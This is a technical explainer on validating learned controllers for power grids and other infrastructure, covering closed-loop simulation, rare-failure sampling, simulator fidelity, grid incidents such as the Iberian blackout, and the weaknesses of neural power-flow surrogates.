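# Testing AI controllers for infrastructure with physics simulators, neural surrogates and rare-failure scenarios

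## What is being validated, and why not on the live system?

Power grids, cooling plants and water networks have run under automatic control for decades, mostly using rules that one engineer wrote and another can read, such as starting a pump when the tank falls to a set level. A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, that developers obtain by training. It may act alone or advise a human operator. Nobody wrote its rules, and developers can tell little from the network's weights about what it will do in a storm, so they have to find out by experiment.

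Engineers run the most important experiments on computers because nobody wants to run them on a working grid. A physics simulator solves the equations of the system numerically. A surrogate approximates such a simulator, or one component of it, with much less computation. A neural surrogate is a neural network that learns the approximation from simulator output or from measurements. Other methods search for the rare combinations of weather, demand and faults under which the controller fails.

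Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a transmission grid or a single room. For a room, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the simplest useful model, a heat balance:

C dT/dt = (Tₒ − T)/R + Q + G

Here T is the room temperature, Tₒ is the outdoor temperature, C is the room's heat capacity, R is its walls' resistance to heat flow, Q is the heat that the heating and cooling equipment adds or removes, and G is the heat from the sun and from whatever is inside the room. The controller reads T and chooses Q, which changes the T it reads next, forming a closed loop. Replaying recorded temperatures and grading the controller's choices leaves the loop open, because a bad choice doesn't change the next temperature the controller reads. Only a closed-loop run can show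 whether small mistakes die out or build up.

### Learned controllers in 2026

A grid operator with an overloaded line can pay power stations to change their output, or can switch connections inside a substation to spread the current differently over the network. Switching is cheaper, but the number of options makes it difficult. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that even a small benchmark grid can have a large set of possible actions. Researchers have turned to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy towards those that earn a reward. The French transmission operator RTE and its partners launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), gave this research an open benchmark.

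Switching tools in control rooms advise human operators. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version of a tool used by the Dutch operator TenneT. It covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid, proposes switching schedules the evening before, and leaves the choice to the operator. It finds these schedules by search and optimisation, so it is not a learned controller. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) observes that the first AI-based tools in transmission control rooms also remain in this assisting role. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes a similar arrangement for the United States, in which software running on top of the existing control system recommends switching sequences. The British system operator NESO found a handful of transmission operators in the early stages of applying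 machine learning to the problem. Learned grid switching was thus still a research subject in 2026.

Automation has gone further in other grid tasks. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission operator, uses an AI tool that decides how much control energy is needed to balance supply and demand, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for a person. The company put it into operation between January and May 2025, and operators regularly review the results. Swissgrid's account does not explain how the tool makes its decisions, so it is unclear whether it counts as a learned controller in the strict sense. The same is true of a platform that the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched in July 2026 for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants. People's Daily Online's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026)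 lists dispatch among the platform's functions but does not say who makes the final decisions.

Data-centre cooling is the clearest case of RL in service. Conventional cooling controllers wait until a sensor registers warmer coolant, which delays their response by three to five minutes, according to Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling software. Its RL agent monitors the electrical power that the racks draw and sends new setpoints to the coolant unit before the heat has fully reached the fluid. Phaidra reports that in tests on live production clusters, the agent cut temperature overshoots during sudden load ramps by 75 to 80% against well-tuned conventional control. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and other evidence is somewhat limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that deployment evidence for learned cooling has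 lagged behind the algorithms, and Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* shows that other firms were still at the trial stage.

How much there is to test depends on where the learned part connects to the plant. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four positions for RL in building control. It can tune the gains of an existing feedback loop, replace that loop, work with a controller that plans using a model, or set the targets that conventional loops follow. Phaidra's agent sets targets. A bad target can still do harm, but the conventional loop underneath keeps its own behaviour, which engineers know well.

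The water-network examples are research on simulated networks. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) and *WaterAdmin* (2026) use EPANET, a program that computes flows and pressures in a water network. In *Gym4ReaL*, an RL agent decides which pumps run and is compared with simple rules, such as keeping one particular pump on. *WaterAdmin* uses AI agents to control a 97-node benchmark network in which a pump can run at 0.3 to 3 times its base speed, though EPANET's built-in rules still control the pumps at the tanks.

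Any such survey is incomplete, because utilities do not have to publish what they run. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said in October 2026 that utilities in his state use AI in their operations but that the extent is not public. A month earlier, New York's regulator had ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) names inspection, outage modelling and customer service as uses, none of which involves closed-loop control of a plant.

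### Failures, cascades and two kinds of check

A scenario is the complete specification of one test: the starting state, the demand, the weather, the faults and their timing. A failure event is a condition that counts as failure, and it must be more exact than "the grid fails". An example is a line that stays above its thermal limit for more than ten minutes.

Grid operators already have a standard set of scenarios from the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. N-0 denotes the intact grid, and N-k the loss of k components at once. The N-1 rule is practical because its list of cases is short. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, but 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples.

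Multiple losses matter because one can cause another. When a line carries too much current for too long, protection equipment may disconnect it. Its current then moves to neighbouring lines, one of which may exceed its own limit and disconnect in turn, starting a cascade. A learned controller will respond to the first loss with an action of its own, which may stop the cascade or make it worse. An N-1 calculation for a fixed network gives the flows after a single loss, but it does not include the controller's response.

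Verification compares a model with a reference model or a specification, while validation compares it with measurements of the real system or with its intended use. For example, a surrogate that reproduces a simulator's voltages to within 1% has passed a verification test, but validation is still needed to check whether the simulator's voltages match those on the real wires.

The word "validation" is often used more loosely. AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic, with a scope ranging from full human control to full AI-based control. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists the "validation" of algorithms in simulated environments among the project's goals. Testing this way always requires validating both the controller and the simulator. A good result is some evidence about the controller, but it validates the controller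 for use on a real grid only to the extent that the simulator has also been validated.

### Why waiting for failures does not work

Phaidra tested its controller directly on the plant, without a model. This was sound for its purpose because load ramps happen all the time in a data centre, an overshoot of a few degrees does limited damage, and the conventional controller is available for comparison. These conditions don't hold for a regional blackout. RAND, the American policy research organisation, warns that an AI system on the grid could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data represent poorly. Nobody could schedule such an emergency for a live trial, or would be allowed to. RAND recommends that regulators set up sandboxes where companies can test such systems first.

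The remaining option is to switch the controller on, watch it and count the quiet days. Suppose that one day of operation is one episode and that the owner will accept a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode. That is not a severe demand, as it amounts to one failure in about 27 years. If the true probability is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that p lies below the limit, n must be so large that a controller exactly at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

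(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, hence n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

With p = 1/10,000, this gives about 30,000 episodes, or 82 years, without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 episodes.

Even these figures make live testing look more practical than it is. Consecutive days share weather, season and equipment out for repair, so 30,000 days contain fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the developer retrains the controller. A company with a hundred similar cooling units could collect 30,000 unit-days in ten months, though units that run the same software through the same heatwave are hardly independent either. The operator of a national grid has only one grid, so it can't shorten the test this way.

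A simulator removes the danger and can run many episodes side by side, but the arithmetic stays unpleasant. Plain Monte Carlo estimation draws N scenarios at random, runs them all, and takes the fraction that fail as its estimate of p. The standard error of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/N). Divide by p to get the relative error r, and solve for N:

N = (1 − p)/(p r²) ≈ 1/(p r²)

If the failure probability p is 0.001, estimating it with a relative error r of 10% takes about N = 100,000 scenarios, because the tester needs to observe about 1/r² failures, here 100, and only about one scenario in 1,000 fails. The 10% is one standard error, so the 95% interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate.

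| True failure probability per episode | Failure-free episodes needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the probability is below this value | Monte Carlo runs needed to estimate it to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

A record with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show how the controller fails, whereas the estimate in the last column comes with a hundred recorded failures that an engineer can study. At one minute of computing per run, 100,000 runs take a single processor 69 days, and a million take almost two years. That is why researchers want faster simulators and scenarios in which the controller fails more often than it does on real days.

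### The proposed test process

Put together, the methods suggest the following sequence. A controller for grid switching serves as the example.

1. Define the failure. The tester states the failure event and, where possible, turns it into a limit-state function, a number that is negative when the plant fails and positive when it does not. If an overload counts as failure after ten minutes, the function can be ten minutes less the duration of the longest overload. A run that scores half a minute has passed, but only just, and a search method can use that information.

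2. State the nominal distribution, that is, the probability distribution from which scenarios are assumed to arise in real operation. It covers demand, weather and fault rates, and also their dependence on one another, since a storm brings down several lines in the same hour. Every probability that comes out at the end is relative to this assumption.

3. Generate scenarios. Draws from the nominal distribution are mostly uneventful days. The tester therefore searches for failures directly, or uses importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that favours failure and weights each result to undo the distortion.

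4. Run the controller in closed loop on a hybrid simulator, in which physics equations do part of the computation and a surrogate does the rest. The policy stays frozen during the run. The protection equipment has to be in the simulator too, because it will act whatever the controller wants.

5. Recheck with full physics. The tester repeats the failures and near-failures on the complete physics simulator to weed out those that the surrogate invented. A sample of the comfortable passes needs the same treatment, as a surrogate can also hide a failure.

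6. Estimate the risk, as a failure probability with an interval around it, and keep the list of failing scenarios.

This workflow combines methods from several fields and is not one established product, but some of its parts are in daily use. GridOptions does something similar to the fifth step. It screens all the switching options with a simplified calculation called DC load flow, narrows them down to about 20 to 30 schedules for the day, and recomputes those with the full AC equations in the same commercial program that TenneT's operators use. NESO calls this pairing of a fast solver with a full check mature. However, the fast solver in GridOptions uses simplified physics, not a neural network, and the schedules it tests are fixed, so they do not react to changing conditions.

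*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) includes a version of the fourth step without the surrogate. It runs a frozen RL policy in closed loop on a simulated 59-line grid, with greater uncertainty about demand than in training.

The closest industrial example is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa put several RL agents in control of the unit that removes acid gases. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, Yokogawa first built a detailed plant simulator, trained the agents on it and exposed them to a wide range of disturbances. It then extended their control one subsection at a time and left in place the plant's safety interlocks, which act independently of the agents. In preliminary results, the unit used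 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power, averaged over ordinary operation. Engineer Live also reports that the agents can adapt to scenarios absent from their training, but it gives no probability of failure in those scenarios.

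## Why are realistic simulators slow, and what do they leave out?

Grid engineers choose among three levels of detail. A steady-state power flow gives the voltages and currents after the grid has settled. Phasor dynamics adds the swings before it settles, and electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation follows the electrical waveforms. More detail takes more computing time, but some failures do not appear at the less detailed levels.

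*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies a common fault, a short circuit between one of a line's three phases and the ground. Protection equipment opens that phase, leaves the other two in service, and closes it again after a fraction of a second. Usually nothing more happens, but occasionally the generators swing against one another while the phase is open and push a distant transformer into an overload that persists after the phase is reconnected.

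### Power flow

A power-flow calculation starts from the power that each node of the grid feeds in or takes out. Active power, P, does useful work. Reactive power, Q, moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment, and it largely determines the voltage. Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis*, derive the equations from the rule that whatever flows into a node must also flow out. In their standard form, for each node k, they are:

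Pₖ = Σₘ VₖVₘ (Gₖₘ cos θₖₘ + Bₖₘ sin θₖₘ)

Qₖ = Σₘ VₖVₘ (Gₖₘ sin θₖₘ − Bₖₘ cos θₖₘ)

V is the voltage magnitude, θₖₘ is the phase angle difference between nodes k and m, and G and B describe the lines. At a node that only consumes power, the engineer knows P and Q and needs V and θ. At a generator, the engineer knows P and V and needs Q and θ. One generator, called the slack, makes up the losses, which are unknown until the calculation is finished.

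The sines and cosines rule out a direct formula, so solvers usually rely on Newton's method. The solver guesses all the unknown voltages and angles, puts them into the equations, and compares the resulting powers with the specified ones. It then works out the Jacobian J, a table of how much each power changes when each unknown changes slightly, and solves the linear equations

J Δx = mismatch

for the correction Δx. It adds the correction to the guess and repeats until the mismatch is negligible.

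The steps can be worked by hand for a single line with no resistance that joins two nodes at the same voltage and can carry at most 1,000 MW. The power flow in MW is P = 1,000 sin θ, where θ is the difference in voltage angle between the nodes. If the line has to carry 500 MW, a first guess of θ = 0 gives no flow and a mismatch of 500 MW. The slope there is 1,000 MW per radian, so the first correction is 0.5 radians, which gives a flow of 479.4 MW. The second correction raises the flow to 499.87 MW, and the third brings it within ten watts of the target. The DC load flow that GridOptions uses for screening replaces sin θ with θ, so its answer is 0.5 radians, about 4.5% below the true angle.

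If the same line has to carry 1,100 MW, no angle satisfies the equation and the iteration never converges. On a large grid, a failure to converge may indicate voltage collapse or just a poor first guess. Such runs are most common when the grid is heavily stressed, and anyone testing a controller has to decide whether to count them as failures.

The power-flow equations also don't include time. Once the line is back in service after the single-phase fault, the steady state is the same as before, so a power flow shows nothing wrong. Control rooms run steady-state N-1 checks continuously, but these checks miss the transient between steady states, which can overload other equipment for seconds (Almada et al.). Similarly, EPANET, the program used in the water-network studies, computes a series of steady states, so it can't show the pressure surge when a pump stops suddenly.

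### Phasor dynamics

Phasor dynamics puts time back in. A generator is a heavy rotating mass, and its speed changes whenever its turbine supplies more or less power than the grid draws:

M dω/dt = Pᵢₙ − Pₒᵤₜ − Dω, with dθ/dt = ω

M is the inertia, ω is the deviation from normal speed, D is the damping, and Pᵢₙ is the power from the turbine. Pₒᵤₜ comes from the power-flow equations, which the program must solve again at every time step because the angles change. Steps of a few milliseconds are short enough because the program treats each voltage as a smooth sine wave close to 50 or 60 hertz and tracks only its magnitude and angle, together called the phasor. With this model, an engineer can see how far the frequency falls, whether the generators stay synchronized, and how the swing after a single-phase fault spreads.

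Most phasor models also assume that the three phases carry equal and evenly spaced waves, which is false while one phase is open. A simple swing model has to represent the partly open line by a single number, the fraction of its normal coupling that remains. Almada and colleagues fitted this number to EMT runs and got a value lower than the two-thirds expected from counting the phases still connected.

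Inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, are harder to simulate because their control software reacts to the waveform within milliseconds. According to *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability*, areas with many inverters may need EMT simulation to capture how these controls interact with the grid. The paper also finds that existing tests, which use small disturbances, may not suit many of the phasor models, and it recommends comparing those models with verified EMT models. A tester who uses only phasor models could miss an inverter that disconnects in response to the waveform.

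### EMT simulation

An EMT program solves the circuit equations for all three phases, typically every 50 microseconds. For an inductor L, the law v = L di/dt becomes

i(t) = (Δt/2L) v(t) + [i(t − Δt) + (Δt/2L) v(t − Δt)]

where the program already has everything in the square brackets from the previous step. The same treatment of capacitors and lines leaves a set of linear equations for the new voltages. The program solves them, updates the controls of every device, and moves on. One simulated second takes 20,000 of these steps, against about 200 for a phasor program with steps of 5 milliseconds. Each step also needs the result of the one before. More processors can share the work within a step, but they do little to shorten the sequence.

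EMT simulation can show the open phase and the inverter's response to it. In practice, it misses slow events, because a ten-second run ends long before a line overheats or an operator picks up the phone.

### What the runs cost

Almada and colleagues cite a figure of about half a minute of computing per simulated second. It is for a parallel EMT code on a reduced 240-node model of the western North American grid. At ten seconds each, the horizon over which Almada and colleagues add up overloads, the 100,000 Monte Carlo runs needed for a failure probability of 0.001 come to:

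100,000 × 10 × 30 s = 30,000,000 s ≈ 347 days

| EMT test on the 240-node grid | Simulated time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One fault, followed for ten seconds | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| One overload lasting ten minutes | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| One day of closed-loop operation | 24 hours | 30 days |
| 100,000 ten-second runs | 11.6 days | 347 days |
| The same for each of 329 lines | 10.4 years | 313 years |

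The runs are independent, so a hundred identical machines would finish the 347 days of work in about three and a half days. A well-funded laboratory could afford that once, but Almada and colleagues stress that the assessment has to be repeated as demand, generation and renewable output change. The last row applies if the tester wants an equally precise estimate for a fault on each of the 329 lines in Almada and colleagues' study.

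The one-day row matters most for a controller that switches substations, since its decisions play out over hours. Running 100,000 simulated days is impractical when each takes 30 days of computing. Detailed simulation has to be reserved for the seconds around a fault, and a faster method has to select which seconds to simulate. Almada and colleagues use EMT runs only to calibrate a fast model, which then does the screening.

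A single power flow takes little computing time, but operators need a great many. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for the French operator RTE, estimate that a real grid needs millions of simulations a day. The assessment looks 24 hours ahead and is redone every 15 minutes. Simulating 1,000 single losses in each of 24 hourly states, 96 times a day, takes 2.3 million power flows. Checking every pair of losses would take 1.15 billion. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, operators currently check mainly single losses and often simulate cases that are plainly safe. EPRI, the American electricity research institute, says that control rooms' contingency tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes.

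Power flow is fairly quick to compute in closed-loop tests, but N-1 checks make the tests much slower. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each power-flow solution takes a hundredth of a second, 100,000 simulated days take 80 hours of computing. With an N-1 check after every decision on a grid of 1,000 components, they take about nine years.

### Errors that computing power does not remove

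A computer a thousand times faster would make EMT run times manageable, but it wouldn't add anything missing from the model. If the model omits a relay that disconnects a plant at a certain voltage, the simulated plant will stay connected at that voltage, however small the time steps are. A surrogate trained on the simulator's output will have the same gap.

Some gaps reflect a lack of knowledge, but others come from how grid companies obtain their models. The owner of a new solar plant normally has to supply the transmission planner with a model of it. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, has described several cases in which the people involved acknowledged that the model intentionally did not match the equipment. In one case, the manufacturer had built a site-specific model that reproduced a voltage-tripping problem and its remedy, but the customer submitted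 a standard library model to the planner because it was easier to get approved. NERC complains that the industry confuses testing a model's quality with checking that it matches the plant. A model can pass a quality test by running smoothly and giving plausible curves, even if it doesn't resemble the plant.

Software is another source of error because it changes after engineers have built the model. In 2022, a grid fault near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants to trip. According to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*, one cause was that the inverter controls drove the current above its rating during the fault, and the inverters' own protection then shut them down. The problem affected inverters from three manufacturers, though one large manufacturer's inverters accounted for most of the tripping. The fix was a new algorithm for the switching logic, which engineers confirmed by connecting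 real control hardware to a simulated grid. Staff had to install the update at each site, and only plants that asked for it received it. NERC noted that the EMT model would also have to change. Two plants with the same inverters may therefore run different software and need different models.

Thant, an engineer at NERC, says in *Lessons Learned from Reproducing a Voltage Oscillation Event in High-IBR Area* that NERC's disturbance reports found that existing models could not reproduce what the inverters did in the reported events. Thant and colleagues did reproduce one event, a local voltage oscillation, by building an EMT model of the surrounding grid and its inverters. One small but critical detail was the delay in the measurements that the controls received. A learned controller that reads measurements would also be subject to delays.

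### The data centres that left the grid

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. The line's automatic equipment tried to reconnect it several times, which produced six short faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared all six correctly, but the grid still lost about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC's *Incident Review* traced all of it to data centres, whose own equipment had moved them to backup power.

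Operators had not anticipated the loss. NERC says planners had historically prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not for a loss of demand on this scale. Its review identifies behaviour that a model would have needed to include. Many data centres count voltage dips, and after three dips within about a minute they switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The review does not compare a simulation with the measurements, so it doesn't show that a specific prediction was wrong.

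A simulator that treats demand as a simple function of voltage would show these data centres' demand recovering after every dip. Even a perfect ten-second EMT run would miss the event, because it would stop before the third dip. After the incident, NERC asked planners to require dynamic models of large loads. Its slides for a Texas working group (NERC, 2025) still listed each facility's response as something the industry needed to understand.

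Two years later the same region had a bigger event. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, reported that about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand disconnected on 22 July 2026, after a single fault that protection had again cleared normally. The first wave was 2,970 MW. Losing that much demand raised the voltage, which disconnected a second wave of 1,099 MW. To show that second wave, the 2024 model would have needed each data centre's high-voltage disconnection settings as well as a dip counter.

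Planners who lack such settings have to make assumptions. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that planners in Texas should by default assume a facility disconnects if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and stays off for the rest of the simulation. The 2024 dips reached 25 to 40% of normal and lasted at least 42 milliseconds. Under the Texas rule, every data centre exposed to them would have disconnected at the first dip, but most of the lost demand actually disconnected at the third.

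The default assumption is meant to be pessimistic, but it is pessimistic only for some failures. Losing demand raises voltage and frequency, so the assumption creates a hard test for a controller that has to prevent high voltage. But losing demand also reduces the current on the lines, so a controller that has to prevent overloads would get an easier test than it should.

### The Iberian blackout

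Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The event was the first of its kind, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, which removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Only 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and the loss of the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. A controller that acts every five minutes would probably not have acted in that time.

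The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), does not say what any planning model had predicted for that day. It is more useful as a list of what a simulator would have to contain:

- Many generators had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system.
- Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power followed their active power and did not respond to the voltage.
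- Small generators, such as household solar panels, disconnected as well. The evidence in the briefing includes a report from a single inverter company.
- Operators switched the shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the Spanish capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The operators' actions also helped create the dangerous state. Earlier that day, the French and Spanish operators had followed their common protocol to damp oscillations in the grid. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the operating range, so it would have passed a steady-state check against the limit. But Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts was only slightly below the voltage at which generators disconnect. A simulator would need to include the operators' protocol and reaction times to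 reproduce the sequence from the oscillations to the blackout.

Simulation did help after the blackout. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduced the cascade with a phasor-type model on a standard 39-node test grid. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the modellers already knew the outcome, and a 39-node grid can't confirm the settings of particular Spanish plants.

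Some of those settings may never be known. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why certain generating units tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Some events happened in parts of the system that the transmission operators can't fully observe, and the panel's list of trips may be incomplete. Engineers who want to correct a model after such a disturbance have to work from the same records.

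## What does a neural surrogate learn, and where does it fail?

A neural surrogate is fast because developers do the slow computation in advance, by running the simulator on many thousands of cases and training the network on the results. It has the simulator's gaps as well as errors of its own, which tend to be largest in the cases a tester most needs to get right.

### Training

Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, describe a power-flow surrogate built by IBM Research, Hydro-Québec and several universities. To make the training data, they take a model of a grid, vary the demand, the line properties and the generators' output, remove a few lines or generators, and solve each case numerically. Each case supplies an input x, which holds the known powers and voltages and the properties of the lines, and a target y, which holds the voltages and angles that the solver found. The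 network turns x into a prediction f(x). In its simplest form, training minimises the average squared error over n cases:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

The training program calculates how L would change with each network weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower L, and repeats this with the next batch of cases. The largest version of GENCO has 20.1 million weights.

A prediction can lie close to its target and still break the power-flow equations. A physics-informed loss therefore adds a penalty:

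L = (1/n) Σᵢ (‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² + μ‖rᵢ‖)

The residual rᵢ is the power mismatch at the predicted voltages, the same quantity that Newton's method drives towards zero. The constant μ sets the residual's weight. GENCO's network also builds its answer in several correction steps, and it receives the latest residual before each one.

The penalty encourages a small mismatch but can't guarantee one. *PFΔ* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 859,800 solved power flows and compares three networks on a 118-node grid. On the intact grid, the network trained on both squared error and a physics penalty had an average mismatch of about 4 MVA per node. The networks trained on squared error alone and on the residual alone each averaged about 35 MVA, though the three also differ in design. Newton's method left less than 0.001 MVA.

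### Speed and what it costs

A trained network performs the same fixed set of multiplications and additions for every case, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. How much time this saves depends on the solver it is compared with, the solver's hardware and the size of the grid. Puech and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing a network on a graphics processor with a solver on a single processor core. They ran the solver on an 84-core processor and the network on one graphics processor of the same generation. The smallest version of GENCO was slower than Newton's method on a 14-node grid, about twice as fast on 500 nodes, and 28 to 29 times as fast on 2,000 and 10,000 nodes. On the two largest grids it took about twice as long as a DC load flow and had similar errors in active power, but it also calculated the voltages, which a DC load flow does not.

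R&D World reports that Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory claimed much larger speed-ups, of up to 1,000 times, for GridSearch, a tool that screens sites where data centres could connect to the grid. Hamann said that studies lasting months or years now take minutes, and that the model is accurate and robust. R&D World gives no baseline for the speed-up and no accuracy test.

Hamann is also a co-author of *GENCO*, although R&D World does not say that GridSearch uses that model. The two speed-ups may be compatible, because a model 29 times as fast as an 84-core processor is about 2,400 times as fast as one core if the cores share the work perfectly. A laboratory that already has a many-core machine should plan with the 29-fold speed-up.

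Generating the training data also takes computing time. Puech and colleagues needed 248 core-hours to produce about 200,000 solved power flows for a 2,000-node grid. The surrogate is 28 times faster, so it saves that much time after roughly 207,000 runs, not counting the time needed to train it. The 100,000 simulated days discussed earlier, with a decision every five minutes, involve 28.8 million power flows, so a power-flow surrogate would easily save more computing time than it took to build. An EMT surrogate is harder to justify. Simulating ten seconds takes five minutes, so 10,000 training runs of that length take one machine 35 days.

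### Few failures, and a loss that hardly registers them

In the data that Puech and colleagues generated for a 2,000-node Texas grid, 1,979 of about 28 million line loadings were overloads, or 0.0071%. Some other datasets contain no overloads because their developers generated them with optimal power flow (OPF), a calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that keep the grid within all its limits. Developers also discard cases that the solver cannot solve. For the Texas grid, 176,415 of 200,000 cases remained. This may remove some of the most informative cases, those in which the grid is heavily stressed.

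Averaging makes the shortage worse. Suppose that one training case in 1,000 is a failure, and that the surrogate's typical error is 1% in ordinary cases and 10% in failures. The mean squared error is then

0.999 × 0.01² + 0.001 × 0.1² ≈ 0.00011

Ordinary cases contribute 0.0001 to the loss and failures contribute 0.00001. Predicting every failure perfectly would lower the loss by only 9%, so errors on failures have little effect on training.

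Averages can also hide very large errors. In Rivera and colleagues' comparison of three networks, the best one had an average mismatch of 5.6 MVA after a single outage, but a maximum of about 690 MVA. Puech and colleagues report average mismatches below 1% of the typical power at a node, but worst cases that are often several times that power.

However, a surrogate can sometimes predict rare conditions well. On lines loaded to between 100 and 110% of their limits, GENCO's average error was only 0.4 percentage points, even though its training data contained hardly any such lines. Puech and colleagues conclude that developers need not add extra overloads to the training data. This is plausible for line loading, because nothing in the power-flow equations changes at 100%. Engineers chose that limit, and the current follows the same smooth curve on both sides of it. The conclusion does not apply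 to failures that change how the plant behaves.

### Trips and voltage collapse

Protection equipment causes an abrupt change when it disconnects something. For example, a data centre drawing 100 MW from the grid may either stay connected after a voltage dip or switch to backup power. If the surrogate's inputs do not include the number of recent dips, two identical inputs can have different outcomes. A surrogate trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, so if both outcomes were equally likely, it would predict 50 MW, which never occurs. Even when the inputs do determine the outcome, a network trained on few examples near the threshold tends to predict a gradual change instead of an abrupt one.

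Voltage collapse has no step, but its curve becomes very steep. Take a lossless line that feeds a load drawing only active power, with the voltage at the sending end fixed at 1. If u is the load as a fraction of the most the line can deliver, the voltage at the load is

V = √[(1 + √(1 − u²))/2]

The table compares this with a model that has data only up to 50% of the limit and extends the slope between 40% and 50% to higher values.

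| Load as a share of the limit | True voltage | Voltage from the continued slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 110% | no solution | 0.89 |

A neural surrogate can become much less accurate outside the range of its training data. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested a version of GENCO trained further on the 118-node grid, raising the load in about 1,000 test cases. The training data stopped at about 1.25 times normal load, while the true load limit lay between 2.45 and 3.43 times normal. Within the training range, the model tracked the voltage at the weakest node. Beyond it, the predicted voltage fell much too slowly as load rose, and errors at the limit were 100 to 1,000 times larger than within the training range.

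Adding hard cases to the training data makes a surrogate more accurate on those cases but less accurate on ordinary ones. In the tests by Rivera and colleagues, the best network's average mismatch was 4 MVA in ordinary cases and 72 MVA close to the limit. When they trained it only on cases at or near the limit, the mismatch close to the limit fell to 37 MVA, but the mismatch in ordinary cases rose to 45 MVA.

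Newton's method can fail to converge near the limit too. Starting from a standard guess, it converged on only 66% of the 118-node test cases and on none for a 2,000-node grid. But an engineer can see that it has failed and try a better starting point, whereas a surrogate returns a plausible voltage whether or not it is correct.

### Errors in closed loop

Simulating a day means using each predicted state as the input for the next step. Let ε be the new error that the surrogate makes at each step, and let L now stand for the factor by which the plant's dynamics multiply an existing error. After n steps the total error is at most

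eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose each step of a surrogate adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. With ε = 0.1% and L = 0.9, earlier errors shrink and the total never exceeds 1%. With L = 1.01, the bound grows to about 166% after 288 five-minute steps, or one day. A surrogate with an excellent one-step score may therefore be useless for simulating a full day, which one-step tests can't reveal.

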